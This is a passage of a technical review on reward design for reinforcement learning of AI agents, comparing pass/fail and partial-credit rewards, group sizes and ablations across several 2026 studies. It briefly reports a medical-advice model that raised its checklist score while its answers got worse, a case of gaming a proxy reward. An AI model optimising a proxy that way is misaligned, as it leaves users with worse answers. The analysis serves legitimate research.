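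Pu and colleagues argue that pass/fail training had seemed to reach a ceiling for two reasons that have little to do with the reward. One is signal starvation. Earlier teams used groups of eight or fewer attempts, which mostly give no training signal on hard tasks. The other is policy drift. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so the agent has to practise each one many times. With repetition, a policy tends to settle into a few habits and its attempts at a task become alike, so more groups give no signal.

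Their method, CANOPY, addresses starvation with larger groups. To make a share τ of groups informative on a hard task, the group size should be at least about

n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, the formula gives a group size of 31.4. The developer estimates p, the success rate, by running the untrained model on the hardest tasks. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 and kept the hardest tasks in training. They call the formula a rough guide, and at lower success rates it gives groups larger than most teams can run. A task with a 1% success rate, for example, would need about 160 attempts.

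CANOPY limits drift in three ways:

- It adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the original model.
- It trains on-policy, making a single update from each batch of attempts and then discarding the batch, so the policy never learns from attempts made by an earlier version of itself.
- It gives every token the agent writes equal weight. Averaging within each attempt first would reduce the weight of each token in a long attempt, and long attempts are often the ones in which the agent recovers from an error.

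Pu and colleagues also count partial credit as a source of drift, because it pulls the policy towards a proxy for success.

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, for 90 steps. At each step it made 32 attempts at all 90 tasks, for a total of 259,200 attempts. AppWorld has two test sets, and the harder one, Test-Challenge, includes apps that don't appear in training. The percentages of tasks completed were:

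| Model and limits at test time | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 100 turns | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| CANOPY, 50 turns as in training | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| CANOPY, 100 turns | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| CANOPY, 100 turns, leaderboard run | 86.9 | 67.6 |

The first three rows are averages over four test runs, and the last is a single run that topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. Most of the headline result comes from training, since the original model does much worse even with the longer limit at test time. The longer limit also contributes, especially on Test-Challenge.

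The training logs match the formula. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. Later, more and more groups gave no signal because every attempt succeeded, and the hardest tasks gave a signal for longest. This limits what partial credit could have added. It can distinguish between failed attempts, but when all 32 attempts in a group pass every test, they all earn 1 under either reward.

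### What the ablations say about the reward

To find out which parts of CANOPY mattered, Pu and colleagues retrained the model from scratch six times, changing one setting each time:

| Version | Test-Normal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit instead of pass/fail | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
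| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | −17.4 |

The type of reward made the smallest difference. Each version had only one training run, and Pu and colleagues describe the 1.8-point gap as "suggestive rather than established". The comparison is good evidence that partial credit isn't necessary in groups of 32, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

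Pu and colleagues go further and say that partial credit had been compensating for too little exploration. If so, partial credit should help a lot in groups of eight, where an agent trained on a pass/fail reward scored only 63.1. They didn't train with partial credit at that group size, so this part of their explanation is untested.

The result for group size is also hard to interpret. The run with groups of eight made a quarter as many attempts in total, and Pu and colleagues say the most important missing check is a comparison with equal numbers of attempts. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for a coding agent, which solved 41.5% of tasks after training with groups of 4, 43.0% with groups of 6 and 43.3% with groups of 16. But its reward had a second component besides correctness, which may have provided a training signal in some groups whose attempts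 all passed or all failed.

When a run makes two updates per batch, the second update learns from attempts by a slightly older policy. The run also makes twice as many updates, each based on half as many attempts. The 17.4-point drop is the combined effect of these changes.

Server stability mattered about as much as any of these choices. Training runs stalled at about 47% before Pu and colleagues stabilised the servers that run AppWorld, and comparable runs reached 73 or 74% afterwards. A server crash is particularly damaging under a pass/fail reward because it looks the same as a failed attempt. Before it calculates the advantages, CANOPY therefore discards attempts that ended because of a server fault.

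The team also applied its approach to repairing software in real repositories. Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. A patch that failed the tests earned 0, but an attempt that produced no usable patch earned −0.2, so the reward wasn't strictly pass/fail. If six of eight attempts produce failing patches and two produce no usable patch, dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of +0.58 for the failing patches and −1.73 for the other two attempts. Under pure pass/fail, this group would provide no training signal, but with the penalty it trains the agent to produce a patch, even a wrong one.

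### Surge AI: partial credit with a gate

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, chose partial credit when it trained Kimi K2.7 Code. Mehta and colleagues used 1,700 of the company's expert-written tasks. Of these, 1,000 require the agent to change a real repository, and the other 700 require it to produce something at the command line.

Two sets of tests grade a repository task. The target checks cover the requested change, and the regression tests cover behaviour that worked before. The reward is

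R = g × (target checks passed / all target checks)

where g is 1 if every regression test passes and 0 otherwise. Passing 3 of 12 target checks therefore earns 0.25 only if nothing breaks, and an attempt that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 regression tests earns 0.

Without the gate, the share of all tests passed would be a bad reward for this task. The attempt that breaks one regression test would earn 111/112, or 0.99, and an agent that changed nothing would earn 100/112, or 0.89. With the gate, doing nothing earns 0, and the agent can't make up for broken behaviour by adding new features. The gate can also leave a group with no training signal, because if every attempt breaks something, they all earn 0 regardless of what else they achieved. The command-line tasks have no regression tests, so their reward is the share of checks passed.

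Mehta and colleagues used groups of eight attempts and justified partial credit with the same calculation as Pu and colleagues. For a task with a 5% success rate, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups, and pass/fail reward gives no training signal from those groups. Partial credit still ranks the attempts in an all-fail group, as long as their partial scores differ.

The case for partial credit is strongest when failed attempts come close to succeeding. Before training, the model failed 83 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark for adding features to existing repositories. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the target checks, and 84% of the failed attempts passed every regression test. One task listed 20 requirements, and the model built almost everything but defined two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 target checks and failed the 16 that called those functions.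 The training reward would give this attempt 0.88, and would give 1 to an attempt that put the functions in the right place. Under pass/fail, the model's attempt would score no higher than one that did nothing.

The example also shows that the weights in such a reward can be somewhat arbitrary. The model missed one of 20 requirements (5%) but failed 12% of the checks, because the test suite happened to check that requirement 16 times.

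Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks that count only complete success. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, with 95% confidence intervals for the gains in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
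| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All the scores went up, although three of the intervals include zero. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain means the model solved five instead of one. The pooled evidence is much stronger, with a combined gain of 7.0 points and an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. This counts Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once because they share most of their tasks.

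Partial credit might teach a model to collect points for unfinished work, but this model still finished more tasks after training. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model with a pass/fail reward, so nobody knows how its gains would have compared.

Partial credit can also help with evaluation when a benchmark is too hard. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* compared two policies by the share of target tests they passed, because neither policy solved a single DeepSWE task.

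### Comparing the two runs

The two training runs differ in almost every respect:

| | CANOPY on AppWorld | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-14B | Kimi K2.7 Code, 1 trillion parameters |
| Training tasks | 90 | 1,700 |
| Visits to each task | 90 | about 1 |
| Attempts per group | 32 | 8 |
| Attempts in total | 259,200 | about 13,800 |
| KL penalty | yes | no |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 2 |
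| Reward | pass/fail | gated partial credit |

Surge AI's run omitted the KL penalty and made two updates per batch, both of which hurt performance in CANOPY's ablations. It may still have worked because of how often it trained on each task. Pu and colleagues say that teams with plenty of new tasks can safely drop the KL penalty, but that the penalty matters when a policy trains repeatedly on the same few tasks.

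Each team's choice of reward also suits the number of tasks it had and the compute each attempt took. AppWorld's small set of tasks made it practical to attempt each one 32 times per step. Surge AI had many more tasks and a model roughly 70 times larger, and a single attempt could fill a context of 262,144 tokens, so making that many attempts at each task would have taken a lot of compute.

Only CANOPY's ablation changes the reward and nothing else, and it has one run per reward. Surge AI's results are evidence for its model, tasks, reward and training method combined, not for the reward alone. The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that expert-written tasks with many separate checks make good training data. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the measured gains, but it makes a comparison with a pass/fail reward, or with cheaper tasks, more desirable.

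The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from a simpler setting, in which a model writes one program for a contest-style problem and can't run it or try again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with both rewards and kept everything else the same, including groups of 16. They also tried RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with at least one success in 16:

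| Model and method | Pass/fail, 1 attempt | Partial credit, 1 attempt | Pass/fail, 16 attempts | Partial credit, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit sped up early training for the first model, but the advantage faded. By the end, partial credit made little difference to the success rate of a single attempt, except with Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the rate by 2.2 points. With 16 attempts, it lowered the success rate by about 2 points in every comparison. Giving more weight to difficult tests didn't help, nor did starting with partial credit and switching to pass/fail a third of the way through training.

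Excluding silent groups, 77.5% of groups contained at least three different partial scores, so a lack of variation wasn't the problem. To see what the updates did, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, and found a correct solution to each. They then made one small update from the group's partial scores and measured whether the model became more likely to write the correct solution. On the whole, the solution's probability barely changed, because the attempts that raised it were largely offset by those that lowered it.

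The share of tests passed was a poor guide to how close an attempt was to being correct. In one problem, the program has to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One attempt used division on an enormous product and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another attempt had a logical error and received less partial credit, but it was a better starting point for a correct solution.

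Li and colleagues asked a language model to sort the failed attempts into those that needed only a small fix and those with the wrong approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 116 of these, the best wrong-approach attempt passed more tests than the best fixable one. The sorting depends on the language model's judgement, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

This may not carry over to Surge AI's tasks. The tests for a contest problem run one function on many inputs, so a program can pass most of them with an algorithm that has to be replaced. Surge AI's checks correspond to separate requirements, and an agent that meets 19 of 20 has usually done most of the work. The usefulness of partial credit may therefore depend on whether the tests measure separate pieces of progress, but none of these experiments varied that.

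Other results are mixed. In the ablations of *Beyond Binary* (2026), also on code generation, training only on the raw share of tests passed did worse than pass/fail, particularly on harder benchmarks. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) favours an intermediate reward of 0.5 for a repair that runs but is incomplete, a distinction that pass/fail removes. When training continued with pass/fail, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%, although the share that were fully correct hardly changed, from 48.0% to 47.5%.

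Practice varies even within a single team. Xu and colleagues give partial credit on AppWorld but not on Gaia2, another benchmark of everyday app tasks, or on programming problems with up to 50 tests.

A controlled comparison for agents would use one model and one set of tasks and vary the reward between pass/fail, a plain share of tests and a gated share. It would need to test each reward with both small and large groups, keeping the total number of attempts the same. Repeating each combination several times would show whether a 2-point gap is larger than the variation between runs, and every run should be scored by complete success on new tasks. If each run took about 2,690 GPU-hours, as CANOPY's main run did, three runs of each combination of three rewards and two group sizes would take about 48,000 GPU-hours. A smaller experiment could test only the combination missing from CANOPY, partial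 credit in groups of eight.

### MAG: when the policy almost never succeeds

More attempts help only if the policy sometimes succeeds, and partial credit helps only if better partial attempts lead towards success. Neither condition seems to have held for the web agents in a third project, *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-9B to complete tasks on working copies of websites such as GitLab and an online shop. The agent sees screenshots and also writes a short instruction for a human user at each step, but the reward depends only on task success.

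Gan and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the required output format. The fine-tuned model solved 6.9% of the test tasks when it chose page elements by numbered marks. They then tried ten versions of ordinary GRPO with groups of six. Some used pass/fail rewards and others added shaping. They also varied the task order, the KL penalty and the penalties for stopping too early.

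None of the ten runs produced a lasting gain. For nine, Gan and colleagues could compare success in the first and last batches of training tasks. Success fell by 5 to 15 points in seven runs and rose by 1 point in another. The ninth appeared to gain 24 points, but it had used a temporary judge that was too generous, and its success rate was 6% under a proper evaluation. These comparisons are rough because each batch contained different tasks, and they present them as a record of what they tried, not as a controlled experiment.

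The silent-group formula explains much of the difficulty when applied to each task separately. When sampling actions at random, as in training, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 4.9% of attempts at the test tasks. If every task had that success rate, 26% of groups of six would be informative. But the model solved only 14.4% of the tasks at least once in six attempts, because its successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks. A group of any size is silent on a task with a success rate of zero.

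Gan and colleagues therefore added successful attempts from a stronger model, GPT-5.5. They ran it twice on each of the 407 training tasks and saved its successes, which covered 139 tasks. For these tasks, each group contained six attempts by the policy and the one or two saved successes. The reward was still pass/fail, and the advantage was the reward minus the group's mean reward, without division by the standard deviation. If all six policy attempts fail and the group includes one GPT-5.5 success, that success gets an advantage of 6/7 and each failure gets −1/7.

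With this change, success on the test tasks rose from 6.9% to 10.9% after five rounds of training and 13.2% after ten. The 95% confidence interval for the gain after ten rounds is 1.1 to 11.5 points. A second version of the agent, which clicked on screen coordinates instead of numbered marks, barely improved, from 7.5% to 8.0%.

While the scheduled tasks were ones that GPT-5.5 had solved, and so had expert examples, nearly all of the 41 groups in each round were informative, meaning that their rewards varied. Those tasks ran out after three rounds for the agent with numbered marks and after five for the other. After that, only a few groups per round were informative.

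Besides adding variation, the expert examples gave the policy actions to copy. When the policy fails every time in a group, training makes only GPT-5.5's actions more likely, so the policy learns largely by imitation. Simply fine-tuning the model on the same successful attempts might therefore have produced some of the gain.

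## GPU fault diagnosis and office workflows: when partial credit stops teaching

Partial credit doesn't help if a policy makes the same mistake in every attempt, because each attempt earns the same fraction and the group provides no training signal. Two projects from autumn 2026 seem to have run into versions of this problem. In both, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already taught the model most of what it would learn, and reinforcement learning with partial credit added little.

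### Diagnosing broken training runs

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built gpu-train-debug, a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks about AI training jobs that have gone wrong. Each task gives the model a faulty configuration, performance summaries and extracts from the logs. The model has to name the fault or faults, work out quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. In some tasks, fixing one fault changes the right value for another, and in others the most alarming line in the log is a distraction.

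A deterministic program recalculates the right values and gives partial credit for each part of the answer. An early version of the benchmark leaked answers through the prompt's metadata, and a simple keyword program scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg fixed the leak, the same program scored 0.296. They wanted a mid-tier model to score between 0.60 and 0.75, so that the tasks would be neither too easy nor impossible, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.676. But they trained a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which before training scored about as low as the keyword program did after the fix.

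They compared four versions of this model. The hard test set has 200 tasks. The out-of-distribution set has 241, with wording and task variants that don't appear in training. The figures are mean scores:

| Version | Hard | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| RL alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |

SFT made two passes over 1,200 training tasks with correct answers. The RL stage used GRPO for 60 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, for a total of 7,680 attempts.

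Sagtani and Garg first planned to compare SFT with RL. In a short pilot, one pass of SFT raised the hard score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. They therefore changed the question to what RL adds after SFT. Before the main run, they wrote down the new tests and the words they would use to describe each possible result.

The main tests covered two types of task: interacting faults and computed quantities. RL after SFT added 0.22 points on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the out-of-distribution set (0.02 to 0.68), taking one point as 0.01 of the mean score. Under the study's preset rules, the hard-set result counts as no detectable gain and the out-of-distribution result as "modest but measurable".

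Even the second result is fragile. The intervals come from resampling the test tasks, with only one training run per version, so the intervals don't include variation between random seeds. The lower limit is 0.02 points, so a little more uncertainty would extend the interval to zero.

RL still had room to improve the score. After SFT, the model was 17.2 points short of a perfect score on the hard set, and RL gained about 1% of those points. The versions with and without RL scored differently on only 17 of the 200 hard tasks.

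### Systematic and random errors

Sagtani and Garg base their explanation on the difference between errors a model makes every time and errors it makes only sometimes. Suppose a task has four equally weighted parts. Model A always gets the first three right and the fourth wrong. Model B gets each part right 75% of the time, independently of the others. A partial-credit metric gives both models an average of 0.75, but a pass/fail metric gives A 0% and B about 32% (0.75⁴).

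A and B differ even more in training. Every attempt by A earns exactly 0.75, so none of its groups provides a training signal. B's scores vary so much that only about one in 900 groups of eight would have all equal scores. The average score after SFT can't show whether the remaining errors are systematic, like A's, or random, like B's. In mathematics experiments, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also found that high SFT scores don't reliably predict later gains from RL.

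Sagtani and Garg checked which kind of error remained in their model after SFT by comparing its three attempts at each test task. The model had a perfect score on 40 of the 200 hard tasks. On 95 of the other 160, all three attempts earned the same score. This was also true of 89 of the 163 out-of-distribution tasks without a perfect score. They propose, as "a mechanistic hypothesis, not a proven claim", that the remaining errors were mostly systematic, which left GRPO with little contrast between scores within each group.

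Three equal scores on a task don't guarantee that eight attempts would also score the same. Suppose each of the 160 tasks has two possible scores. If 95 of the tasks always give the same score, at least 59% of groups of eight attempts will have equal scores. But the same test result could arise if every task gave its more common score 84% of the time. Three attempts would then agree 59% of the time, and eight attempts only 24% of the time. Training also used a higher sampling temperature than testing, which makes the training attempts more varied.

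Attempts with different errors can also get equal scores. One that misses the batch size and one that misses the learning rate may both earn 0.75. GRPO can't learn from that group either, but here the cause is how the reward adds up the parts, and different weights could give the two attempts different scores.

The result for RL alone raises a bigger doubt, because that version gained only 1.6 points on the hard set despite starting 69.1 short of a perfect score. Sagtani and Garg report how often all attempts in a group scored the same after SFT, but not for the original model, so it isn't clear that such groups held this version back. Perhaps 60 steps at a low learning rate were too few to change the policy much. The run made about half as many attempts as Surge AI's coding run and 3% as many as CANOPY's. Too little training would explain both RL results.

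So the study can't determine whether the tasks, the reward or the optimiser was the limiting factor. Counting the silent groups during training would test the hypothesis directly, and a longer run would test the alternative. Neither should cost much, since the whole project used $8.69 of computing. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, one RL algorithm and one kind of task. The SFT examples were also perfect, because the same program generated the tasks and their answers. If the examples were scarce or faulty, SFT would probably leave more room for RL to improve the model.

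Sagtani and Garg also suggest that groups whose scores cluster around one value give GRPO only a small signal. The signal may instead be noisy, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences, as with the blank lines in the OpenEnv rubric. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this for a model that recommends items and earns a reward based on how many people named them. In a group where only one attempt scores, naming an item that one person in 40 chose can earn the same advantage as naming one that all 40 chose. One training run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps, although another with a different model and a control on length trained normally.

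Evidence from mathematics and physics supports the broader idea that RL mostly reduces random errors. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models, all trained with RL on rewards for correct final answers, with the models they started from. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved.

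Yang also trained a model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it didn't improve on 293 other hard problems. These models received no partial credit. Partial credit might have helped them build up to a first success, but it can't reinforce a step that never appears in any attempt.

### CompoWorld: high checklist scores, few finished tasks

The AllSpark team's *CompoWorld* (2026) trains agents for office work that involves several online services. The team used coding agents to build 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, and to write tasks that by default combine five of them. In one example, the agent helps a user prepare a community meetup. It has to find the instructions in a shared mailbox, reply to every confirmed volunteer except those on an exemption list, and check the weather forecast. If snow is forecast,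 it must move the meetup online and send new invitations. The result is graded against a list of conditions, mainly by checking the final state of the services.

The team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then used GRPO on 1,000 tasks. Its tests included AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows across several apps. *AutomationBench* (2026) gives no partial credit in its official score because "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows," but developers still use partial scores to track training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the report on another agent model, gives both the pass rate and the partial score because the pass rate alone doesn't show most of the change between versions.

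CompoWorld's training raised the average partial score on AutomationBench from 41.9% to 72.7%, and the share of tasks completed from 10.3% to 32.3%. The completion rate is lower partly because an agent must meet every requirement to complete a task. If a task has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, its average score is 90% but it completes the task only 35% of the time.

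The gap causes trouble when the average is also the training reward. After SFT, the model already met most of the easy criteria, so its average reward was high and the team found it hard to raise further. Choosing tasks with lower scores didn't solve this, because on the hardest ones the model could struggle to meet even one criterion.

### A higher reward for criteria that attempts often miss

CompoWorld's solution is to give more weight to the criteria that fewer attempts in the group meet. Suppose N attempts at a task are graded on M criteria, and let bᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt i meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The pass rate of criterion j, its weight and the reward for attempt i are

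pⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢⱼ

wⱼ = λ + (1 − pⱼ)

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼbᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

The constant λ, set to 0.01, leaves a small weight on criteria that every attempt meets. An attempt earns 1 only if it meets every criterion. The team used groups of eight, but four attempts are enough for an example:

| | Record updated | Manager told | Customer emailed | Invoice corrected | Plain average | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
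| Attempts 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Attempt 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Pass rate | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | | |
| Weight | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 1.01 | | |

With a plain average, every attempt earns 0.50, so the group provides no training signal. With the new weights, attempt 4 has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. The update makes emailing the customer more likely, but it also makes telling the manager less likely, because attempt 4 didn't do that. If the policy then tells the manager less often, the weight of that criterion rises in later groups, which pushes the policy back toward telling the manager.

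The invoice has the largest weight but doesn't affect the update. To see why, write the advantage as a sum over the criteria:

Aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ(bᵢⱼ − pⱼ) / (σ Σⱼ wⱼ)

If every attempt fails criterion j, then bᵢⱼ and pⱼ are both 0 and the criterion drops out of the sum. The reweighted reward therefore can't correct a systematic error, however much weight it gives the criterion, a limit that *CompoWorld* acknowledges.

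A second limit is that reweighting does not change the update when the attempts in a group differ on only one criterion, because that criterion's weight scales both the reward differences and σ, and cancels. Reweighting is most useful for a policy that makes several kinds of random error, some more often than others.

The team trained with and without reweighting the reward and compared scores on an evaluation set. The reweighted run started lower, at about 0.63 compared with about 0.68 for the plain run. It moved ahead around step 50, and by step 140 it scored about 0.76 and the plain run about 0.67. Because the score kept rising under the new reward, the result suggests that the original reward was part of what had limited it.

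But the comparison is only suggestive. The starting gap of 0.05 is more than half the final gap of 0.09. If both runs started from the same SFT model, the starting gap must come from noise or a difference in scoring. Also, CompoWorld gives only evaluation scores for the two runs, so it isn't known whether the reweighted run completed more tasks.

The effect on benchmarks was smaller. RL with the reweighted reward improved on SFT by an average of 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, and the team attributes most of its overall improvement to SFT. In a separate SFT-only experiment, the model trained on 3,000 examples completed 32.67% of AutomationBench, compared with 32.33% for the final model after RL. On SkillsBench, which tests agents that use ready-made instructions for different jobs, the SFT-only model scored 40.9 and the final model scored 47.7. If RL started from that SFT-only model,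 SkillsBench accounts for about 70% of the total gain across all eight benchmarks.

The team doesn't report benchmark scores for RL with the plain average, so the 1.2 points measure the effect of the whole RL stage, not the reweighting alone.

### A plain average that worked

Surge AI used the plain average as the training reward in a customer support project, and the share of fully completed tasks rose substantially. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where an agent uses 23 tools to look up orders, check whether parts are compatible and answer customers. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a language model judges the agent's final response against it. The reward is the share of criteria met, but a task passes the evaluation only if the response meets every criterion.

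They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each. After one epoch, its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The paper gives no confidence interval for this gain, but the model also improved on benchmarks with other graders. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in many apps, its score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

The Toolathlon results resemble the pattern Yang found. The share of tasks the model solved in all three runs almost doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%. The share it solved in at least one run rose less, from 29.6% to 35.2%, so much of the improvement was in reliability.

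Unlike CompoWorld's model, GLM 4.6 wasn't trained with SFT on examples of the same tasks before RL, so it may have had more random errors left for RL to correct. But the two projects also differ in model, tasks and group size. The Corecraft result shows that training on a plain average can increase full completion. There was no run with another reward for comparison, so we can't tell whether the plain average was the best choice or whether something else limited the gain.

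A plain average also lets an agent make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this in medical advice, having trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of checklist criteria. The model's score on a similar checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and the urgent advice sometimes appeared far down.

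When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. The original reward was aimed at the wrong target, and combining the criteria differently helped. The scores come from a language model applying the doctors' criteria, but judges from two model families, working without the checklist, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. These were single answers, not long agent tasks. In Corecraft, the agent fully completed more tasks as training went on, so there is no sign that it was collecting easy points at the expense of finishing.

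### A bonus for passing every test

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, added a completion bonus to partial credit for agents that work at the command line. If f is the share of tests an attempt passes, its reward is

r = f + 0.2 if f = 1, and r = f otherwise

An attempt that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9, and one that passes all ten earns 1.2, including a 0.2 bonus. Suppose four attempts pass 50%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the tests. The bonus changes their advantages from −1.69, +0.39, +0.39 and +0.91 to −1.51, +0.10, +0.10 and +1.31. The update then reinforces the complete solution more strongly and barely reinforces the two 90% attempts.

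The bonus can't provide a training signal when all attempts in a group pass the same share of tests, because they still earn equal rewards. It also makes no difference in a group with only two different scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them.

Shen and colleagues report that their reward raised the share of tasks with useful variation from 49% under pass/fail to 86%. By the same reasoning, all of that increase comes from the partial credit. The bonus affects only how strongly the update favours complete solutions, and they don't report a run without the bonus.

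The closest test of such a bonus is in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which compared three rewards for following written instructions, all based on the same checklists. Pass/fail gave an overall score of 58.1, the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mixture of the two gave 55.7. Doubling every reward changes nothing in GRPO, so that mixture is equivalent to SETA's rule with a bonus of 1 instead of 0.2.

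In that setting, the more the reward favoured full completion, the better the result. *AdvancedIF* suggests that partial credit encourages a model to settle for meeting only some of the criteria, and that it also adds noise when the judge misgrades individual criteria. Neither explanation has been tested separately. The ranking may not carry over to long agent tasks, where full success is rarer and pass/fail rewards leave more groups without a training signal.

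SETA also adjusted its tasks to the model it was training. Shen and colleagues measured how well Qwen3-8B did on each task, then had a language model write harder versions of tasks that Qwen3-8B usually solved and easier versions of those it only partly solved. Among the simplified tasks, the median share of tests passed rose from 6% to 38%. By contrast, Sagtani and Garg set the difficulty of gpu-train-debug using a stronger model than the one they trained, and SFT then changed which errors remained. They now recommend choosing tasks on which a model still makes random errors after SFT.

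Every attempt in a group can also fail because the task itself is faulty, which no change to the reward or the optimiser can fix. For example, one of SETA's tests might require a file name that the instructions never mention. The reference solution would still pass, because the same language model wrote both the solution and the test. Shen and colleagues therefore had another model inspect every task on which all attempts had failed, and removed the 94 it found faulty, about 2% of the total.

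For the RL run, they also left out tasks that were too hard for the model, sampled 560 of the rest, and skipped groups whose rewards were all equal. Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaged over eight test runs, rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. The combination worked, but no run changed only one part of it, so we don't know how much the tasks, the partial credit, the bonus, and the skipping of equal-reward groups each contributed.

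## Phone agents: the same apps with a different reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments that change only an agent's reward, in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (GUI stands for graphical user interface). They trained the same phone-agent model twice on the same apps, data and tasks. When any route to the goal earned the reward, the share of test tasks the model completed rose from 38.71% to 51.61%. When only one route per task earned the reward, the share rose only to 41.08%.

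The apps come from MobileGym, a simulated phone that runs in a web browser (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026). It has 28 apps, including imitations of WeChat, Alipay, Spotify and Reddit. The agent sees only screenshots, and it taps, swipes and types. The simulator stores the state of every app as structured data, so a program can check, for example, whether the right alarm is gone, however the agent deleted it. The simulator can also start eight attempts from the same state, as group-relative training requires. Both are difficult on real phones, because most apps hide their internal data and actions such as payments can't be undone.

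Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters that reads images and text. They used 192 task templates, each an instruction and a starting state whose details can vary. Each training step included eight attempts at each of 12 tasks, so covering every template once took 16 steps and 1,536 attempts. The test used three versions of each of 155 templates, for a total of 465 episodes. Of those templates, 132 had appeared in training with different details and 23 were new. An episode counted as a success if the agent reached the goal and then ended the attempt properly.

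| Training reward | Successes out of 465 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 180 | 38.71% |
| Any route to the goal | 240 | 51.61% |
| One reference route | 191 | 41.08% |

Rewarding only the reference route removed about four fifths of the gain from training, although it made no task harder to complete. An agent that left that route could still reach the goal, but its reward was 0.

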